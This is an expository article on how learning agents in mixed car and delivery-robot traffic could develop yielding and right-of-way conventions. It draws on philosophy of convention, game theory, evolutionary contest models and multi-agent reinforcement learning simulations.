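# Emergent Yielding and Priority Conventions in Mixed Vehicle and Robot Traffic

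## What a traffic convention is and how trained agents could acquire one

A traffic convention is a pattern of behavior that road users follow because they expect others to follow it, although a different one would also have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. Other conventions concern who goes first, and they matter most where no sign or signal sets the order. Computer-controlled vehicles that learn to drive by trial and error on shared roads could also develop such conventions, without anyone telling them who has the right of way.

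Suppose a car is on a narrow service road and a delivery robot, a small wheeled machine that carries parcels at about walking pace, is on a path that crosses the road. The crossing has no stop line, sign or traffic light, and at their present speeds the two will reach it together. The spot where they would meet is a conflict point, a place where two paths cross or merge and which two road users cannot safely occupy at once. If both keep going, they collide. If both stop, they lose time and it is still unsettled which goes first. If only one slows or stops to let the other pass first, both get where they are going. Slowing or stopping in this way is called yielding, and the road user who goes first has priority, or right of way.

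A cue is an observable difference between two road users, such as speed, arrival time or side of approach, that determines which one yields. Under priority by speed, for example, the slower road user yields, so a robot waits for a faster car.

A robot that waits for a car may be following a designed rule or an emergent convention, and the two can look the same to an observer. People set designed rules through law, code, a reward function or the road layout, for example by programming the robot to stop for cars or painting a line where it must wait. An emergent convention appears in trained agents although no reward term, map feature or line of code prescribes it.

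"Mixed traffic" can mean automated vehicles driving among human-driven ones, or vehicles sharing space with smaller robots, cyclists and pedestrians. The encounter at the crossing is mixed in both ways if a person is driving the car. Each kind of mixing creates a different difficulty. A human driver has habits that the robot's training may never have included, and the two parties cannot simply swap roles because they differ in size and speed.

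### Regularity, convention and norm

Plenty of regular behaviour is not conventional. The philosopher David Lewis drew the line in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from coordination problems, situations in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, a regularity R in a recurring situation is a convention in a population if the following holds in every instance of the situation, and if this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

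1. All members of the population act in line with R.
2. Each of them expects the rest to do the same.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. When at most one person is failing to conform, everyone would rather that person conformed too.
5. Some rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would have had the same support if people had been following it instead.

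Driving on the right is a convention because people would drive on the left if everyone else did. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, since people would do both whatever others did. A robot whose software halts it whenever anything moves within five metres isn't following a convention either. It yields to every car, but it would still halt if every car halted for it.

Yielding fits some of Lewis's conditions awkwardly, and the best-known problem is with the fourth. The economist Robert Sugden objected that some stable conventions divide a contested good, and that the party who gives way under such a convention would prefer the other party to give way too. A robot that waits under priority by speed might get home sooner if the car broke the convention and stopped, depending on the payoffs, specifically how bad a standoff is for the robot. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf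 therefore drop the fourth condition and keep most of the rest.

The common knowledge condition fits machines less well, because a trained neural network holds no beliefs about what other networks know. Several philosophers reject the condition even for people, and Tyler Burge's reason also applies to machines. Members of an isolated society may believe that theirs is the only possible language, yet they still follow a convention, because another language could have served them whether or not they know it. A weaker reading is enough for trained agents. It requires that each agent's behaviour works well given how the others behave, and that a different pattern would also have been stable. Saying that an agent "expects" the car to go first is then shorthand for saying that its behaviour works only if cars do go first.

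Some philosophers treat the fifth condition as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no test. Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a convention is by how likely it was to emerge, so an outcome that nearly always appears is only slightly conventional. This idea is useful for trained agents because researchers can repeat the training many times and see how often a convention emerges.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), self-interest is enough to keep people following a convention once it exists, whereas a social norm also depends on beliefs about what others think one ought to do, and sometimes on the threat of punishment. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition for learning agents, in which social norms are patterns of group behaviour maintained by approval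 and disapproval. Its traffic example is the horn. Honking at a driver who barges through a crossing is a sanction, but a crash is not, because nobody inflicts it to express disapproval. Agents that are rewarded only for arriving without a crash and cannot punish one another can therefore acquire a convention but not a norm in this narrower sense.

### How agents learn by trial and error

Most of this work uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents at once by trial and error. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary. An agent is whatever makes the decisions for one vehicle or robot. At each time step it receives an observation, such as its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles, and selects an action, such as braking or accelerating. The simulator then advances one step based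 on all the agents' actions and sends each agent a reward, which is a number. A collision might bring a large negative reward and a short trip a positive one. An episode is one run from start to finish.

The policy is the function that turns observations into actions, or into a probability for each action. It usually starts out random. After a batch of episodes the learning algorithm $L$ takes the recorded data $D^z$ and the current policies $\pi^z$ and produces new ones:

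$$\pi^{z+1} = L(D^z, \pi^z)$$

Actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats, often over millions of episodes.

A single learner in a fixed world searches for the best way to act. When several agents learn at once, each agent's surroundings change because they include the other agents, whose policies are also changing. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity and warn that agents can keep adapting to one another in cycles. Even if the agents settle, there may be several stable outcomes, and which one they reach can depend on chance events early in training.

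The crossing shows how this could produce a convention. Suppose that early in training the policies are close to random, but the faster road user happens to keep going in 60% of encounters and the slower one in 40%. A slow agent that keeps going runs into a fast one 60% of the time, while a fast agent that keeps going runs into a slow one only 40% of the time. Keeping going is therefore riskier for the slow agent, so the next update makes it yield a little more often, which makes keeping going even safer for the fast one. After enough updates, the fast agent nearly always goes and the slow agent nearly always waits. The reward never favored that order of passing, and the same process could have ended with the slow agent going first if it had happened to keep going more often early in training.

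The example simplifies real training, where the initial bias may not be accidental. For instance, fast vehicles take longer to stop, so an untrained policy that brakes at random may fail to stop a fast car in time more often than it fails to stop a slow robot.

### Self-play, shared networks and cross-play

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other road users. Some authors use the term more loosely, for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm. Usually, all the agents share one neural network. Each agent feeds its own observations into the network and receives its own action, and the network learns from the experience of all of them. Albrecht and colleagues note that sharing a network can be much faster than training separate policies. It also requires roughly symmetrical roles and observations described from each agent's own point of view.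 Two cars easily meet these requirements, but a car and a delivery robot may need separate networks, or a shared one that takes the type of machine as an input.

When two agents share a network and receive the same observations, they get the same action probabilities. If the network always picks the most likely action, both go or both stop. Only a difference in their observations can reliably break the tie, which is why a cue is so important. Each update to the network changes both agents at once, so they can settle on a convention without ever meeting a partner that learned a different one.

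Self-play is known to often produce arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025, *Expected Return Symmetries*). Cross-play, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tests for this by pairing agents from independent training runs that differ only in their random starting point, or "seed". They regarded it as an easier substitute for a test with people, reasoning that agents that cannot coordinate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to coordinate with humans.

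Imagine that training run A settled on "faster first" and run B on "slower first". Within each run every encounter goes smoothly. Now put a fast agent from A opposite a slow agent from B: both go, and they collide. Put a fast agent from B opposite a slow agent from A, and both wait. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the current way of scoring this. Write $A_{\text{fast}}$ for the policy that run A learned for the fast road user, $B_{\text{slow}}$ for the one that run B learned for the slow road user, and so on, and let $J$ be the expected total reward of a pairing. The cross-play score is then the average over the two possible pairings:

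$$XP(A, B) = \frac{J(A_{\text{fast}}, B_{\text{slow}}) + J(B_{\text{fast}}, A_{\text{slow}})}{2}$$

If a smooth passage scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, agents from runs A and B score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores, averaged over many runs, indicates that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applies the cross-play test to driving agents because they might learn conventions peculiar to one run. A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because agents from different runs can coordinate for two reasons. They may follow no arbitrary convention, or every run may have arrived at the same one. In the second case, the convention is real but not very arbitrary on O'Connor's scale, and something in the set-up or the physics of driving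 probably favoured it.

Cross-play also includes tests that pair trained agents with partners from outside their training method. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) treats pairing agents within one training method as too weak a test on its own and adds partners trained by other methods. Driving policies can also be tested with human replay, in which the policy controls one vehicle and all the others repeat recorded human trajectories. The recorded vehicles cannot respond to anything the policy does, including by yielding.

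### Where design can enter

People choose a simulator's roads, vehicles, sensors and what counts as success, and any of these choices can introduce a rule that nobody wrote down. "Without explicit design" is therefore a matter of degree. *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up that illustrates most of the choices that can introduce rules this way, and the following checklist applies to any experiment of this kind.

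- Reward: does any term favour an order of passing, or blame one party for a crash? Pal and colleagues give +1 for arrival and −1 for a collision, and they penalise both vehicles equally without asking which was at fault. They add small penalties for jerky control and for distance still to cover. Their training maximises the sum of all agents' rewards, so an agent's yielding can pay off through the time it saves someone else.
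- Map: does it contain lanes, stop lines or marked crossings? Even a bare road has a direction and a width. The agents in this set-up that choose their own path do so by deviating from a line along the middle of the road.
- Observations: which cues can the agents detect at all? These agents receive distance readings from the last five time steps, enough to infer how fast others are moving. Without some such input, priority by speed could not arise. They also receive a traffic signal as a bare number (0, 0.5 or 1), with no indication of which value means "stop".
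- Limits on movement: what can the agents physically do? In one version each vehicle runs along a fixed track and controls only its acceleration. Lanes cannot emerge there, as Pal and colleagues point out, though an order of passing still can.
- Starting positions: who tends to arrive first, and from where? If robots always start nearer the crossing than cars do, then "first come, first served" and "robots first" produce the same behaviour, and nobody can tell which one the agents learned.
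- Human data: did the policy begin by imitating recorded drivers, or did the developers choose among trained versions by how human they looked? Either route can bring in a human convention ready-made.
- Sharing: do all agents use one network? That prescribes no particular convention, but it makes agreement on some convention much easier to reach.

A result can still count as evidence when an entry on this list applies, but training had less left to settle. The same experiment can be strong evidence about one convention and none about another. It helps to ask whether the set-up would have rewarded the opposite convention equally. It clearly would for driving on the left or the right of a symmetrical, unmarked road. This is less clear for a fast car and a slow robot, because stopping the car and stopping the robot have different consequences, and a simulator that models braking already builds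 part of that difference into the rewards.

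## What game theory predicts about who yields

Game theory describes an encounter by listing what each party can do and what each gets from every combination of actions. In a simple model of the car and the delivery robot at the unmarked crossing, each decides once, at the same moment, whether to go or yield. If both go, they crash and score −10 each. If only one goes, it scores 2, and the other, which arrives slightly later, scores 1. If both yield, neither moves and each scores 0. The table gives the car's score first.

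| | Robot goes | Robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Car yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its action alone. When the car goes and the robot yields, the robot would fall from 1 to −10 by going, and the car would fall from 2 to 0 by yielding. The same holds with the roles reversed. Economists call this kind of game Chicken, and biologists call it Hawk-Dove. Each party does better by going if the other yields, but a crash is the worst outcome for both.

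In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) call two conventions incompatible if it is not an equilibrium for one player to follow the first while the other follows the second. "Car first" and "robot first" are incompatible. Lerer and Peysakhovich also explain that self-play works so well in games like Go because one side's gain is the other's loss, so a policy that has reached equilibrium against copies of itself is safe against any opponent. Self-play is less reliable on roads because the crossing game offers no such guarantee.

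There is also an equilibrium in which both parties choose at random. Let $p$ be the probability that the other party goes. Going then earns $-10p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 12p$ on average, and yielding earns $p$. The two are equal when

$$2 - 12p = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{2}{13} \approx 0.154.$$

If each party goes with this probability, both go in $(2/13)^2$ of encounters, or about 2.4%. In 26%, one goes while the other yields, and in the remaining 72% both yield. Each party's average payoff is 0.15, compared with 1.5 if they took turns.

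A heavier crash penalty does not solve the problem. With a penalty of −100, the equilibrium probability of not yielding falls to 2/103 and crashes become very rare, but both parties yield in about 96% of encounters.

### Why identical agents need a cue

Two identical delivery robots that share a network and observe the same thing can reach either stable outcome, in which one yields and the other goes, only if chance or an observable difference makes them act differently. Longer training does not change this.

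If only chance can break the tie, the network makes each robot go with the same probability $p$, and each earns $3p - 13p^2$ on average. Training that maximises the joint reward would move $p$ towards the best value, $3/26$, which earns 0.17. If each robot's contribution to the updates depends on its own reward instead, training moves $p$ towards $2/13$. Both values earn far less than the average of 1.5 per robot when one goes and the other yields.

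*A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) compares two ways of solving Chicken. If the players choose separately, the equilibrium in which both randomize is unstable, and a small difference between them grows until one always goes and the other always yields. If they must use the same strategy, there is only one stable solution, which is random when the temptation to go is high enough. Robots that share a network must use the same strategy unless a cue distinguishes them. With a cue, the network can learn one response for the faster robot and another for the slower one, which allows the two efficient outcomes, where one robot goes and the other yields.

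Chance can also create a cue. Real encounters last several seconds, and a policy that acts partly at random may brake one robot a moment before the other. At the next time step, both robots can observe that one is moving faster, and the network can act on the difference. A deterministic policy never produces this difference in a perfectly symmetrical encounter.

Geometry often provides a cue for who should yield. When two paths cross at a right angle, one vehicle has the other on its right and the other has it on its left, so their situations differ even if the vehicles and their speeds are identical. Two robots meeting head-on in a passage too narrow for both have no such difference, because each is straight ahead of the other. Side of approach also fails when four vehicles arrive at once from four directions, because each has another on its right and all of them would wait under a "yield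 to the right" rule. Ranking by speed works for any number of vehicles, unless some have the same speed.

### Signals, contests and consistent losers

A traffic light solves the crossing game with an outside signal. When one party has a green light and the other has a red, the party with the red scores 1 by waiting and −10 by going, while the party with the green does worse by stopping. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which the parties receive linked signals and each does best by following its own, provided that the other does too. A light that favours each side half the time gives both an average of 1.5. A cue such as speed or side of approach can serve the same purpose without any equipment, because both parties can observe it during the encounter.

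Biologists reached a similar result while studying why animals often settle disputes without a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can outperform once a whole population follows them. In their simplest contest, an animal can escalate or merely display, and it gains $V$ by winning and loses $D$ if injured. If $D$ exceeds $V$ and nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability $V/D$. This is the counterpart of going with probability 2/13.

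Once the animals can tell their roles apart, for instance as the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer, the random strategy stops being stable and two others take its place. One is "escalate if you are the discoverer, retreat if you are the latecomer", and the other is the reverse. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the difference in roles can settle priority even if it has no effect on who would win a fight or who needs the resource more.

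But agents must be able to read the cue. Suppose that agents follow priority by speed, that each is the faster party half the time, and that each independently misjudges who is faster with probability $e$. Both then go in $e(1-e)$ of encounters. An agent that judges itself the faster faces a partner that goes with probability $2e(1-e)$, and in the crossing game going is the better choice only if that probability is below 2/13. The convention is therefore stable if agents misjudge the cue in less than about 8.4% of encounters. At 5% the convention still holds, and each agent's average payoff is 0.88, far more than from choosing at random. But both parties go in 4.75% of encounters, twice as often as under random choice. A stable, efficient convention can produce more crashes than no convention, because agents that trust the cue go much more often.

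Unlike most of the biologists' cues, speed is something an agent can change at will. Maynard Smith and Parker analyse a related problem they call bluff, in which features such as manes make an animal look bigger without making it a better fighter. In their model, bluff spreads if opponents cannot tell it from real fighting ability. A vehicle that speeds up on its approach to win priority is doing something similar, and selfishly rewarded agents have an incentive to learn this when speed decides priority.

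Grafen (1987) raises another objection in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, arguing that a cue cannot settle important contests if it would make some individuals lose for the rest of their lives. If an animal can breed only on a territory and would never get one by deferring to owners, it has nothing to lose by fighting. Grafen calls a difference between contestants divisive if using it as the cue would create permanent losers, and gives adult size as an example.

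If faster vehicles have priority, a delivery robot must almost always yield, since nearly every car is faster. At a quiet crossing this hardly matters because the robot loses only a few seconds. On a busy road, however, a robot that yields to every car might never cross. If its reward function penalizes an undelivered parcel nearly as much as a collision, a long wait removes its incentive to keep yielding. Priority by speed is therefore more stable where gaps in traffic are common.

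### When priority by speed is efficient

A convention is efficient here if it costs the two parties less time in total than the opposite order. Consider a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that brakes to a standstill at a constant rate $a$ and then accelerates back to $v$ at the same rate. Each phase takes $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/2a$ metres. The whole manoeuvre takes $2v/a$ seconds over a distance of $v^2/a$ metres, which the vehicle would otherwise have covered in $v/a$ seconds. The time lost, before any waiting, is

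$$\frac{2v}{a} - \frac{v}{a} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

If a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s each stop and then return to speed, braking and accelerating at 2 m/s², the car loses 5 seconds and the robot loses 0.75 seconds, a difference of almost seven times.

Waiting usually adds to the difference, because a car that yields to a robot waits longer than a robot that yields to a car. A car 4.5 metres long must travel 5.1 metres to clear the path of a robot 0.6 metres wide, which takes about half a second at 10 m/s. A robot 0.7 metres long needs about 1.8 seconds to clear the path of a car 2 metres wide.

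In general, let $c$ be the value of a second to each party and $w$ the time it must stand still before it can proceed. Priority by speed is efficient when

$$c_{\text{slow}}\left(\frac{v_{\text{slow}}}{a_{\text{slow}}} + w_{\text{slow}}\right) < c_{\text{fast}}\left(\frac{v_{\text{fast}}}{a_{\text{fast}}} + w_{\text{fast}}\right).$$

Speed is only one of the terms. A loaded lorry at 5 m/s that brakes and accelerates at 0.5 m/s² loses 10 seconds by stopping, so it should go ahead of the faster car. A slow bus with forty passengers should probably go ahead of the car too, if every passenger's time counts equally. Between a car and a small robot, most of the terms favour letting the car go first, unless the robot's delivery is much more urgent than the car's trip.

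None of this affects training unless the reward depends on time, either through an explicit penalty for delay or through the common practice of discounting later rewards. If agents earn the same reward for arriving at any time before a distant deadline, the 5 seconds and the 0.75 seconds don't change what they earn.

### Why the slower party could still go first

The crossing game can also be scored in seconds lost. For simplicity, this version leaves out ordinary waiting and counts a crash as 100 seconds lost for each party. If both yield, each loses the time it takes to stop and restart, plus another 5 seconds while they sort out who moves.

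| | Robot goes | Robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −0.75 |
| **Car yields** | −5, 0 | −10, −5.75 |

The car and robot lose a total of 0.75 seconds under "faster first" and 5 seconds under "slower first", but both conventions are stable. Under "slower first", a car that refuses to yield to a robot that will cross anyway raises its loss from 5 seconds to 100, and a robot that stops for a yielding car loses time and gains nothing. This inefficient convention remains stable as long as the car's crash penalty exceeds the 5 seconds it would save by not yielding, as almost any sensible penalty does.

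Agents can get stuck at "slower first" even when they are rewarded for their total score. The total would improve if both switched to "faster first" together, but it gets worse if only one switches. An algorithm that improves the policies in small steps can therefore stay at "slower first".

Maynard Smith and Parker found the same pattern in contests between a larger and a smaller animal. They call it the common-sense outcome when the smaller animal retreats and the paradoxical outcome when the larger one does. If the larger animal would win a real fight with probability $x$, the paradoxical outcome is stable when $D/V > x/(1-x)$. So an animal that wins two fights in three would defer to a smaller one if the harm from injury is more than twice the value of winning. The paradoxical outcome lasts because animals that follow it never fight one another, while a rare individual that breaks it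 risks injury. Maynard Smith and Parker think such outcomes are unlikely in nature, partly because animals cannot judge size perfectly.

Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* points out that either convention depends on how damaging a fight would be, even though animals in a population that follows it normally never show how they would fight. Similarly, once almost every trained robot waits, the car's policy encounters few robots that don't, so it may get little practice at stopping for one.

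### How learning selects a convention

If both conventions are stable, the outcome depends on where learning starts and how it proceeds. In the earlier example, the faster party goes in 60% of encounters early in training and the slower one in 40%. In the original crossing game, going is better than yielding by $2 - 13q$, where $q$ is the probability that the other party goes. The difference is −3.2 for the faster party and −5.8 for the slower one, so both learn to yield more at first, but the slower party has the stronger reason to. Once the slower party goes in fewer than 2/13 of encounters, going becomes better than yielding for the faster party, which then learns to go more often while the slower one keeps learning to yield.

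Lerer and Peysakhovich call the set of starting policies from which learning ends at a given convention its basin of attraction. In the original crossing game the two basins are symmetric, but the game in seconds favours "faster first". If car and robot begin with the same probability $p$ of going, the advantage of going is $10 - 105p$ for the car and $5.75 - 105p$ for the robot, so learning moves them towards that convention. Maynard Smith and Parker found a similar bias in contests where one animal has more to gain. A population that began by ignoring the difference would evolve towards the common-sense outcome rather than the paradoxical one, although both were stable once established.

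Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied a model called adaptive play, in which different players play the same game many times. Each player chooses the best reply to an incomplete record of what others have done, but occasionally someone makes a mistake. A run of mistakes can shift the population from one convention to another. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one convention, which Young calls stochastically stable. If the game has two roles and two actions, and players see a small enough sample of the record, the stochastically stable convention is the one that takes the larger share of mistakes to upset.

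When payoffs are measured in seconds, cars do better to start yielding under "faster first" once more than 9.5% of robots go by mistake, while robots do better to start yielding under "slower first" once more than 5.5% of cars go by mistake. "Faster first", the efficient convention, is therefore harder to upset, so adaptive play selects it in the long run.

That is the best theoretical argument for expecting priority by speed, but it is a weak guide to any one training run. It applies to the long run, which may be extremely long when mistakes are rare, while training stops after a fixed number of steps, usually with less and less random exploration. A population that starts in the wrong basin may therefore stay there. Young's players also respond to samples of past play, whereas a neural network adjusts all its behaviour a little with every update.

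Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how fast a convention can form when agents know only their own history. Their model repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population to play a game. Each agent follows the "highest cumulative reward" rule, switching to the other action if that action has earned it more in total over the last $m$ rounds. The rule cannot refer to particular agents or to the names of actions, so it cannot have "drive on the right" built in. For a class of symmetric games with two actions, they proved that, given enough rounds, the population reaches a convention with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and then never leaves it.

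The crossing game falls outside that class, whose conventions require everyone to take the same action, because one party must go while the other yields. It fits the class if agents can use relative speed as a cue. Suppose each agent chooses between two rules, "faster first" and "slower first", and is the faster party half the time. Two agents with the same rule earn 1.5 on average. Two agents with different rules crash in half their encounters and stand still in the other half, for an average of −5. Choosing a rule is then like choosing a side of the road, so the theorem applies. This assumes that agents already treat speed as the relevant cue. In a realistic simulator, they have to discover that as well as settle on a rule.

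Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that no rule of this local kind can guarantee a convention among $n$ agents in fewer than the order of $n \log n$ rounds. In simulations of a simple coordination game, their rule came close to that limit when agents remembered only the last $2n$ to $3n$ rounds. Forgetting helped because old experience described how others used to behave. With 100 agents and 800 rounds, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials when they kept their full memory, and in 3,298 when they wiped it each time they changed action. Adding possible conventions reduced success only slowly, as their number had to more than quadruple to halve the number of successful trials.

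Sen and Airiau's *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* moved closer to reinforcement learning. Its agents learn from repeated encounters with changing partners, which Sen and Airiau call social learning to distinguish it from learning against one fixed opponent. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) describes how this framework represents two cars that reach an intersection at the same time from neighbouring roads. Each agent learns separate policies for two roles, having the other car on its left and having it on its right. Encounters are private, so an agent learns only from its own, and it cannot recognise individual partners.

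Mukherjee and colleagues then placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid and had them learn which side of the road to drive on. Agents scored 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. "Left" and "right" each emerged in roughly half the runs. Similarly, Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) found in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* that either direction could win priority at a simulated intersection. Mukherjee's agents settled on a side in about 100 iterations when they used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, but took about 50,000 with fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the average of what it has seen others do. Agents that met only their nearest neighbours agreed sooner than agents that could meet anyone, although Mukherjee and colleagues had thought that small neighbourhoods might split the population into rival conventions.

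Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, report from earlier work that two populations that seldom interact can develop different norms. They also added agents that never learn and always drive on the right. One such agent didn't change how quickly the population agreed on a side, but two or more sped up agreement. In mixed traffic, human drivers and robots with hand-written rules could act as fixed agents to which the learners have to adapt. The experiment measured how quickly agents agreed when either side was equally good, so it doesn't show that a few fixed agents could overturn an existing convention.

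### What the models leave out

All these models reduce an encounter to one choice between two actions. They also mostly assume that agents meet in random pairs, know their role and suffer equally in a crash. Real road users can adjust their speed many times before reaching the conflict point, and this changes the argument for priority by speed in two ways.

A vehicle that sees the conflict early can yield without stopping. If it slows gently and arrives just after the other has cleared, it loses only the clearing time, which with the dimensions above is about 1.8 seconds for the car and half a second for the robot. The faster party should still go first, but the advantage is smaller than when yielding means stopping, which loses the car 5 seconds and the robot 0.75.

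Late in the encounter, however, the car can no longer yield. Braking at 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so it must begin 2.5 seconds before the conflict point. The robot needs 0.56 metres and can wait until less than 0.4 seconds before. Between those two moments, only the robot can still stop in time. An emergency stop by the car shortens this interval, but eliminates it only if the car brakes several times harder than the robot. "Slower first" therefore works only if the car notices the robot early enough to stop, while "faster first" also works in late encounters. A simulator with many blind corners may therefore favour "faster first" even if its reward does not penalise delay.

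When agents can see only part of the scene, who yields can depend on who can see whom. A driver may not see a knee-high robot behind a parked van, and a car that detects nobody will go. If the robot can detect the car, its best reply is to yield, whichever is faster. Agents trained in such conditions might learn that the party with the better view yields, and an observer could easily mistake this for priority by speed.

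The two parties rarely face equal harm from a crash either. "Slower first" is stable only if a crash is worse for the car than yielding, and a collision with a light robot might only scratch the car. A cyclist would bear most of the injury in a crash with a car, and so has a strong reason to yield even when moving faster. Pal and colleagues' simulator gives both parties the same crash penalty, so its agents may settle on an order of passing that road users with unequal risks would not.

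## Small simulations in which right of way and lanes appeared

*The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2003) describes an early simulation that used no neural networks. It put 40 cars on a ring-shaped road, two lanes wide and 100 zones long, with half driving clockwise and half counterclockwise. At each move, a car advanced one zone and picked the left or right lane. Its choice depended on which side other cars were using in each direction, whether a car was directly ahead, and its own habit, a running tally of the sides it had used. When two cars collided, two new cars with randomly drawn dispositions replaced them.

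Cars could settle on the same side of the road, but they didn't always. In one run, 18 of the 40 cars kept to the opposite side from the rest and dodged oncoming cars. No car crashed after the first few moves, so no new cars entered and the split became permanent. Drivers who can see and dodge well enough don't need a convention. Habit made agreement more likely, and it helped most when cars had a limited view of 10 zones ahead.

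Mukherjee and colleagues found that the learning drivers always ended up on the same side, even with two added drivers that did not learn and kept to opposite sides. The learners could not see a partner coming and move over, so they could coordinate only by settling on a shared side.

In both models the agents chose between two ready-made options. Simulations with neural networks later gave them more to work out.

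### Seven behaviours from one reward

The reward in Pal and colleagues' 2020 simulator has four parts. At time step $t$, agent $i$ receives

$$r_{i,t} = \mathbb{1}[\text{arrives}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{first collision}] - \frac{1}{T}\left\lVert\frac{a_{i,t}-a_{i,t-1}}{a_{\max}}\right\rVert_2 - \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{d_{i,t}}{d_{i,0}}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise, $a$ is the action, $d$ is the distance left to the destination and $T$ is the length of the episode. Leaving the road counts as a collision. The third term discourages jerky control and the fourth makes delay costly. A vehicle that stands still halfway along its route for a tenth of the episode loses 0.05. A crash costs it almost 2, because it pays the penalty and also forfeits the reward for arriving.

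Each vehicle senses its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which sends out beams of light at equal angles and measures the distance to the nearest object within 50 metres along each beam. To imitate poor perception, the simulator sets a fixed percentage of these readings to zero at every time step. All vehicles share one policy network, trained to maximise their total reward. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward from every vehicle's observations, but it is used only during training. After training, each vehicle acts only on its own observations.

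Pal and colleagues report seven behaviours:

- Traffic signals: vehicles crossing a four-way intersection learned to stop at one value of the light and go at another.
- Lanes: vehicles that could choose their own path kept to the right side of the road. With eight of them, two lanes formed there.
- Right of way: the vehicle that reached an intersection first usually left it first.
- Communication: each vehicle could send a one-bit message to the one behind it. The messages followed the sender's heading more closely as perception got worse.
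- Fast lanes: on a one-way road, faster and slower vehicles separated to different sides.
- Following distance: vehicles kept enough space to match the speed of the one in front 98.45% of the time. Human drivers in nuScenes, a set of driving recordings, did so 99.56% of the time.
- Crosswalks: vehicles slowed for pedestrians, and most stayed more than 6 metres away from them.

Some of these are not conventions. The simulated pedestrians cross at a constant speed and never react, so the opposite rule, "pedestrians wait for cars", could not have emerged. Keeping a safe distance is sensible whatever others do. The test for it is also lenient. It requires a gap of only $\Delta s^2/2a_{\max}$ metres, where $\Delta s$ is the difference in speed, so a car that closes at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs half a metre.

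The traffic light is a better example because the reward did not tie any of its values to stopping. After training, Pal and colleagues watched each policy drive and worked out which value it treated as red. The signal's meaning was therefore arbitrary, but the designers had supplied the light itself, and an outside signal of this kind solves the crossing game.

Speed served as a cue only in the fast-lane result, where it affected which side of the road vehicles used, not who yielded. Each vehicle had an "acceleration rating" that scaled its limits on speed and acceleration, and it took this rating into account when choosing its path. The faster vehicles ended up on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of the usual practice in countries that drive on the right. Real motorways have reasons to keep slower traffic on the right, such as exits on that side. The simulated road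 had no exits or oncoming traffic, so separating by speed was useful, but the faster vehicles could have used either side. The reversal is good evidence that the agents were not copying a human rule.

### Why noise and crowding led to lanes and signals

Pal and colleagues varied the share of dropped sensor rays and the number of vehicles, and concluded that these two factors did most to produce road rules. A vehicle alone at the intersection ignored the light because it gained nothing by stopping. Violations fell as the number of vehicles rose and as perception got worse.

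At low density, Pal and colleagues' vehicles circled the intersection as if it were a roundabout, and at higher density they formed lanes. Without a lane convention, two vehicles that meet head-on near the middle of the road must each work out where the other is going and swerve in the correct direction. That is manageable with perfect sensors, but with unreliable ones it is safer for both to have kept right from the start, because they then pass each other even if their sensors are wrong. Keeping right makes the route slightly longer, so it is worthwhile only if dangerous meetings are common. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the traffic, since four vehicles form six possible pairs and eight form 28.

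Similar reasoning applies to the traffic light. A vehicle that can see the crossing road clearly can drive through on red when nobody is coming. Noise removes that option, but only the lidar loses data, so the vehicle can still read the light. The light then becomes its most reliable information about whether the crossing road is clear.

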